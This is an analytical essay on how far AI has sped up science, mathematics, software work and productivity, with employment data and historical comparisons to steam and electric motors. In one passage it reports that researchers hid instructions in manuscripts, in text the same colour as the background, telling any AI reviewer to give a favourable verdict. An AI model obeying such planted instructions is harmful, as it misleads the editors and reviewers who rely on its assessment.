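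For a few months there seemed to be strong evidence that AI speeds up the whole research process. The late-2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large company that gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 of its scientists. The paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more product prototypes. Economists and newspapers cited it widely because it was the only study to follow discoveries through to products.

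In May 2025 MIT, the author's university, disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. The paper's numbers are too unreliable to use, and no study of comparable scope has replaced it. So there is no good evidence that AI has sped up the arrival of new materials in products, though it may yet do so.

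### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the clearest case in which a specialised system improved a field's final output. The traditional method divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A ten-day forecast made this way takes a supercomputer about an hour. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, learned from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours. It makes a ten-day forecast by predicting six hours ahead 40 times in a row.

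*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) found that GraphCast, a machine-learning model, made its forecast in under a minute on one machine and was more accurate than the leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physical model, began running its own machine-learning system daily. The Centre says its system is up to 20% better than the physical model on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

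This case was unusually easy because forecasters had decades of consistent data, could check every forecast within days without anything like a clinical trial, and could pass the results on through existing national weather services.

Weather forecasting still needs physical models. Machine-learned systems start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that physical models help to produce, and they were trained on records that physical models helped to fill in. They also do worse than physical models on unprecedented weather. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that machine-learned systems tend to underestimate record heat, cold and wind, the events for which good forecasts are most valuable.

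### Open problems in mathematics

If broad models can speed up any science from start to finish, they should be able to speed up mathematics. Mathematicians don't have to wait for clinical trials or laboratory experiments, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean.

A year ago, researchers mainly used AI models to find papers. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there only meant he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing research he had missed, which was useful but produced no new mathematics.

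By August 2026 AI had solved several open Erdős problems outright. At Epoch AI's request, Bloom then chose the 68 he considered most significant and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Epoch AI turned these into a benchmark in which a model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other leading models solved none.

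Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each solution was cheap, but finding out which problems Astra could solve was expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra also failed in 172 attempts at the other problems, most of which it tried between two and five times. It might still solve some of them with more attempts. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it would fail three times in a row would be about 30% (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

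Having to write everything in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

The benchmark soon looked like an underestimate. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which had meanwhile worked on problems across much of mathematics.

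### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by that model on 372 groups of related problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders cannot verify this without access to the model.

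One manuscript presents a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than known methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thought it was surely one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. His wife, a mathematician, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

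Retraction Watch reported that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that one. It also revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof.

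A Lean proof guarantees that the statement written in Lean is true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result holds may therefore be studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

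The larger delay is in understanding the proofs. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet, and his wife thought the one she was reading looked like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it straight in the bin had he received it as a journal editor. If an expert needs a month for each manuscript, reading all 722 will take about 60 years of work. A few hundred mathematicians could share the work, but the model needed only hours for each result and can produce more.

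Whether mathematics has sped up therefore depends on its purpose. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only by-products. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted, takes a similar view. It restates the rule that the people who publish a proof should understand it, have checked it and take responsibility for it. By that standard, the release made reading proofs, rather than finding them, the step that limits progress.

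An engineer who only wants to use a theorem can rely on it once it has been checked, without following the proof. But few of these results have an immediate use. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, a calculation central to AI. For tables with n rows and columns, it would cut the number of steps from about n^2.37 to n^2.25, or to about a third when n is 10,000. Earlier methods of this kind have so much overhead that nobody uses them in practice, and this one may have the same problem.

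AI seems to have greatly sped up proving theorems, at least those with sound Lean proofs. No broad model can yet be said to have done as much in any other science.

### Where the ideas came from

The new proofs also show how AI searches through combinations of ideas. One of Astra's results concerns the soficity problem, roughly the question of whether rearrangements of finite sets can imitate every group, a basic kind of algebraic structure. Scientific American reports that the key step joined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes it to superhuman patience in fitting ideas together rather than to a profound leap.

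That may understate it, since in Weitzman's account most human discoveries are combinations too. Both papers had been available to everyone for seven years. If the literature still contains many useful pairs, an AI that reads all of it could find many of them quickly. Progress would slow again once the easy pairs had been found, unless the new results could themselves be combined with others.

People still seem to choose most of the questions, although this too may be changing. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in the company's release. Those problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

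Credit is often hard to divide. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. A similar dispute followed when Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have sped up the final stage of a project for which people had supplied the question and much of the evidence.

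In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do research on their own. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

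Two projects are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. People who have spent months on a question may also judge AI's work on it harshly. But the result is consistent with AI's record in mathematics. In both fields, AI did the part with a definite test of success, which was whether the code ran or the proof compiled. The agents in the machine-learning projects had no such test for whether their study was credible.

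### The effect on the whole literature

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI users moved towards subjects with plenty of data, and the range of topics narrowed by about 4.6%. Papers that used AI also prompted less follow-up work.

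The threefold difference does not measure the effect of AI, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories publish more anyway and are also likely to adopt new tools early. Most of the papers also predate today's broad models, so the study mainly describes specialised machine learning. The narrowing is small, but it is the more worrying finding. If ideas come from combining distant fields, scientists who concentrate on a few well-studied areas may make fewer unexpected discoveries even as they publish more papers.

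In Hill and Stein's study, AlphaFold drew biologists towards proteins they had neglected. One likely reason is that it supplied data where there had been none, whereas most AI tools need researchers to provide the data.

Economic theory does not settle which effect will dominate. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI as a tool that fills in gaps between things scientists already know. Weak AI makes it easier to work close to existing knowledge, so scientists stay there, and only quite capable AI encourages them to explore further away. Bazzichi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms combine ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they succeed, because they give the inventor a bigger lead until a rival invents something better. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms are at first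 more inclined to try them. But as AI does more of the research, rivals also catch up sooner, and beyond some point firms prefer small, safe improvements.

The two models are compatible, because Gans varies how capable AI is and Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many research tasks it does. Theirs is also the more generous about what partial automation can achieve. Leaving out constants, they assume

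research effort = (AI's work)^α × (people's work)^(1 − α)

where α is the share of tasks that AI does. If AI does half the tasks and its work grows a hundredfold, research effort grows tenfold. This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1. With the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, even unlimited AI on half the tasks would raise effort by only 35%. Nobody has measured the elasticity for research. The drug trials suggest that it is low in medicine, where no amount of molecular design can stand in for treating patients.

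AI also makes it easier to publish shoddy research. According to Retraction Watch, an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found references to nonexistent papers in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some researchers have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts, in tiny letters the same colour as the background, telling any AI model a reviewer might use to give a favourable verdict.

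Fake references still affect fewer than 0.4% of papers, but they are only the errors that a program can easily find. Reviewers have to find the rest, and AI has not tripled the time they have to do so. The number of papers per scientist is therefore a poor measure of how much faster science is progressing, since it would rise even if AI only made papers quicker to write.

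## What AI has done to productivity and employment

Productivity is output per hour of work, so its measured growth depends on which output a study counts. Papers, lines of code and answered customer queries are easy to count, but employers and customers care about the results. In software, the most closely studied field, AI has a large effect on the amount of code people write and a much smaller effect on the software they release. Its effect is hard to detect in national statistics.

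### Tasks and workers

Customer support was one of the first jobs in which economists measured the effect of generative AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at the same time, such as a fault in the product.

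Customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. They suggested that the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain.

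Resolved issues are close to what the employer wants, so counting them gives better evidence than counting messages sent. But the agents all provided technical support for businesses, and the result may not apply to other kinds of support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved conversations with customers but not the outcomes of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

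Early experiments with programmers found gains too. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which programmers finished a small task 55.8% faster with AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI increased the number of tasks completed by 26%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers needed for a more complex task by about 21%, but with a wide margin of error.

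*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) identifies problems with such experiments. One experiment's task was to write a basic web server, and AI models have seen many of those in training. Counts of completed work can also rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they had listed the tasks first, splitting up the work afterwards could not affect the result.

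The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%.

Screen recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better, probably because it had little to add to an expert's knowledge of a million-line program.

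The trial had few participants and used tools that are now well over a year old. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened matters more today, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity still comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

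The trial may also have missed the tasks where AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

This became a serious problem when METR repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The table shows the raw results from METR (2026). A negative number means AI saved time.

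| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same programmers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks that AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but it calls these data very weak evidence of how much. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who rely on AI. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

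An experiment can miss AI's effect on productivity if participants leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI makes three of them ten times faster but doesn't affect the other seven. The total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will show no effect.

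A reanalysis of the data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI sped up the work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten a lot. So the programmers could partly predict where AI would help, and leaving those tasks out of the experiment would have lowered the average measured speedup.

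In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2 (METR 2026). Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days, but the display may not matter much to the project.

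Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

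Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead of relying on self-reports. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody could do that much in a day without help, so these contributors' work has clearly changed. But AI models made the time estimates, and the time needed to reproduce a change by hand is weak evidence of whether it was worth making.

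Studies also disagree about who gains. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones became more productive. In customer support, less experienced workers gained more. One possible reason is that a new support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, while a programmer has to know whether suggested code fits the rest of the program.

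### From code to products

Programmers can write twice as much code without their firm producing twice as much. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

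The company reached its target after ten months. The average active programmer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. This increase also reflects the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they began to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. By this measure, AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Programmers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output rose further as they used it more.

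Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because the programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Those who were about to have a productive few months may have used AI more because they had more to do. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower estimates are not clearly different from zero.

The programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures do not measure how useful the additional code was.

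The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the latter figure is not clearly different from zero. This helps explain why METR found a slowdown while other studies found large gains, since the projects in METR's trial were ten years old on average.

Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and by the end covered 84% of pull requests.

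Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though code that works today could still become hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month in nine months. That is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

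*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect further, to the software that people publish and use. The economists studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Most programmers now use some AI, which makes it hard to find a comparison group that doesn't, so they matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

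They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on an assigned task alone. The table shows how much each generation increased different kinds of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

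| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Autocomplete and interactive agents led to 145% more commits and 30% more releases, so about four-fifths of the gain in commits did not carry through to releases. The results are often summarised as 180% more coding and 30% more releases, but the 180% figure also includes autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly.

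The percentages are also averages that count every programmer equally, and the least active programmers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of programmers increased their commits by 217%, but they started at 0.4 a week, so they added less than one commit a week. The most active quarter started at 20.7 a week and gained 62%, or about 13 more. Across all four groups, total commits rose by about 70%, less than the headline figure of 109%.

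People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Even if that whole rise came from busy people adopting Docker, the same effect would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

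The economists attribute the loss to people still having to review, test, combine and publish what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The estimate comes from assuming a chain of such steps and calculating how strong the bottlenecks would have to be to produce the pattern in the table, so it is not independent proof that human work is the bottleneck.

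Other explanations probably account for part of it. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, so lines of code exaggerate the gain at the start of the chain. A count of releases may understate the gain at the end, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without publishing more often.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, though by very different amounts. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

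The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. There is also a limit to how many apps people want to use, however cheap programming becomes. However, the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves. Much of the benefit of cheaper code could come from programs like one that saves an accounts department a day a week, which would never appear in an app store even if AI wrote it.

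### Profits

In its August 2026 survey of companies, the consultancy McKinsey found that more large firms than a year earlier said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen.

The share can stay flat even if the gains are growing, because a firm that earned an extra $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year counts once in each year. The firms also report these gains themselves, and they may know no better than METR's programmers what would have happened without AI.

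Higher productivity does not necessarily raise profits. A translation agency that halves its costs with AI can keep the savings, but if all its competitors do the same, they will probably cut their prices to win customers, and the savings will go to the people who need translations. A law firm that bills by the hour could lose revenue by working faster. Profits are therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps the economy, but they affect how much firms will keep spending on AI.

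### Employment

If AI lets each worker do more, employers may need fewer workers, or they may sell more because the work has become cheaper. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose labour is the only cost, output per worker rises by 15%, as in the customer-support study, and prices fall to match. If customers buy ε% more for each 1% fall in price, employment is multiplied by

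1.15^(ε − 1)

If the elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5, employment falls by about 7%. If ε is 1, employment stays the same, and if ε is 2, it rises by 15%. Customer support probably has a low ε, since a household whose internet connection fails won't make more calls just because support has become cheaper. Demand for software may be much more elastic. The same productivity gain could therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another.

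The best-known evidence that AI has already affected jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for many American employers, to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can do little. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed jobs since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same jobs saw no similar decline. In their August 2026 update, employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

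The 19% gap compares employment among exposed workers with employment in the comparison group, so it can arise even if fewer than 19% of the exposed jobs have gone. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, for example, an 11% fall among exposed workers would produce the same gap (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap also doesn't measure what happened to the people concerned, some of whom may have found other work or stayed at university.

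Young workers can lose out even though novices in customer support gained most from AI. An assistant that makes a novice almost as good as a veteran also lets a firm handle the same number of calls with fewer novices. In other jobs, AI may do the simple work that firms used to give to beginners, such as fixing small bugs, while experienced staff check it. In the 2025 study, the decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them with their own work.

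Remote work could instead explain the employment gap between beginners and experienced workers that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute to AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a great deal by sitting next to experienced colleagues. If working from home makes beginners harder to train, firms will prefer to hire people who already know the job.

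In 2025 the three economists excluded jobs that people can do remotely and still found a gap, which is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation. But this also excluded most of the work that AI does best, so the result is weak evidence about programmers or analysts. The timing somewhat supports AI as the cause, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, the technology industry hired unusually many people in 2021, which could have hidden a problem with training beginners remotely until hiring slowed.

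Interest rates are another possible cause, because they began to rise sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back. The Stanford study compares workers within the same firm, so a slump that affects all of a firm's staff equally cannot create the gap. However, firms in trouble often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which affects beginners most. A more convincing test would compare firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

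In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but neither their earnings nor their hours had changed noticeably. The records are much more reliable than people's own estimates of AI's effects. But the study covers the first two years of chatbots, before agents became widely useful, and an average over all workers can hide problems among the youngest.

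*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a study by Manning and Aguirre of how well American workers could adapt if AI displaced them. The study found that many workers who are highly exposed to AI are well placed to adapt, but that about 7.2 million highly exposed workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are poorly placed to do so. This is an estimate of vulnerability and does not show that any of them have lost work.

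### The national figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity by dividing the output of American businesses by the hours people work in them. Productivity has grown by an average of about 2% a year since the late 1940s, but growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the Bureau's early estimates for 2025, productivity fell in the first quarter and grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third. AI's effect on productivity cannot have changed that much in six months, so most of the swing must have other causes.

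The effects researchers have measured would be hard to see against such variation. If AI saves 3% of working time for a third of all workers, and they use that time productively, national productivity rises by 1%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year if the gain is spread over three years. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so even if 30% more releases meant 30% more valuable software, output would rise by only 0.6%. Gains of this size are worth a lot of money in the US economy, but they would be hard to detect in quarterly figures.

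The business cycle causes much of the variation in productivity. When sales recover after a weak period, firms usually get more work out of their existing staff before hiring, so productivity jumps. When sales fall, firms keep people on for a while with less to do, and productivity drops. If firms hold back from hiring because they are worried about the economy, productivity can rise in a way that looks much like automation.

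Investment in AI also raises labour productivity, even if AI is no use to the firms that buy it. A running data centre employs few people, but companies pay a lot for its services, and these payments count as output. More generally, workers produce more when they have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes this effect by subtracting the contribution of capital, but the calculation depends on how quickly the equipment loses its value. If statisticians assume that AI chips last six years but the chips are obsolete after three, their estimates of the capital in use will be too high and TFP will be wrong.

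Comparing industries seems a better way to isolate AI's effect, though it is still difficult. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have sped up most in the industries that use it most. But those industries include software and finance, which were quick to adopt earlier technology and may have been improving faster anyway. They are also more sensitive to interest rates than, say, restaurants. Economists have only a few years of data with which to separate these influences.

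Official statistics miss some benefits of AI. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on why GDP does not capture free digital services or many improvements in quality. If someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical report or settle a dispute with a landlord, nobody pays and GDP does not change. If the chatbot replaces an hour with a lawyer, GDP falls, even though the person gets the same advice for less money. Productivity statistics could therefore understate what AI does for people, but this does not show that the missing benefits are large. To measure them, researchers would have to ask users what they would accept to give the service up. When METR surveyed technical workers, they said they would sacrifice a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this evidence weak because the answers varied so much, with some people offering more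 than their entire estimated pay.

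## How long earlier technologies took to change the economy

AI's small effect on national productivity so far is weak evidence of how large its eventual effect will be, because steam, electricity and computers also had small effects at first. All three were general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries could use them and that they prompted further inventions in each. Their effects were delayed mainly because early versions were often too expensive or too crude for most uses, and because firms had to retrain workers and rebuild workplaces before they gained much from the improved versions. Rapid progress in AI could make the technology better and cheaper sooner without speeding up these changes within firms.

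### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, adds two parts:

contribution = (share of income earned by the equipment) × (growth of equipment per worker) + (industry's share of output) × (growth of its own productivity)

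Between 1850 and 1870, for example, railway profits were 2.1% of national income and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year. Multiplying these figures gives 0.12 percentage points. Railway output was 4% of the national total and railway productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.14 points. Railways therefore added about 0.26 points a year.

The table shows the totals for steam engines, railways and steamships together, with Crafts's figures for American computers and communications equipment for comparison.

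| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam power added almost nothing to growth in output per worker during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Its largest contribution came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, when it accounted for only about a third of that growth.

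Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Before these improvements, water power was cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not match it in total horsepower until 1830. Steamships also had to carry their own coal, which took up cargo space. In 1870 a steamship could not profitably travel more than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and lighter steel hulls had made voyages from Britain to California worthwhile.

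Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories that steadier engines made possible. He thinks these benefits also came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's contribution larger but no earlier. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the second part of the formula should count, because investors in railways would have earned a normal return elsewhere. That would halve steam's contribution at its peak, to about 0.21 points.

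### Electric motors

Electric motors were useful long before most factories were ready to use them. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed half around 1919 and reached nearly 80% by 1929.

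In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn sections of the same shafts. This saved some energy, but the machines stayed where they were. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them, so they could build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

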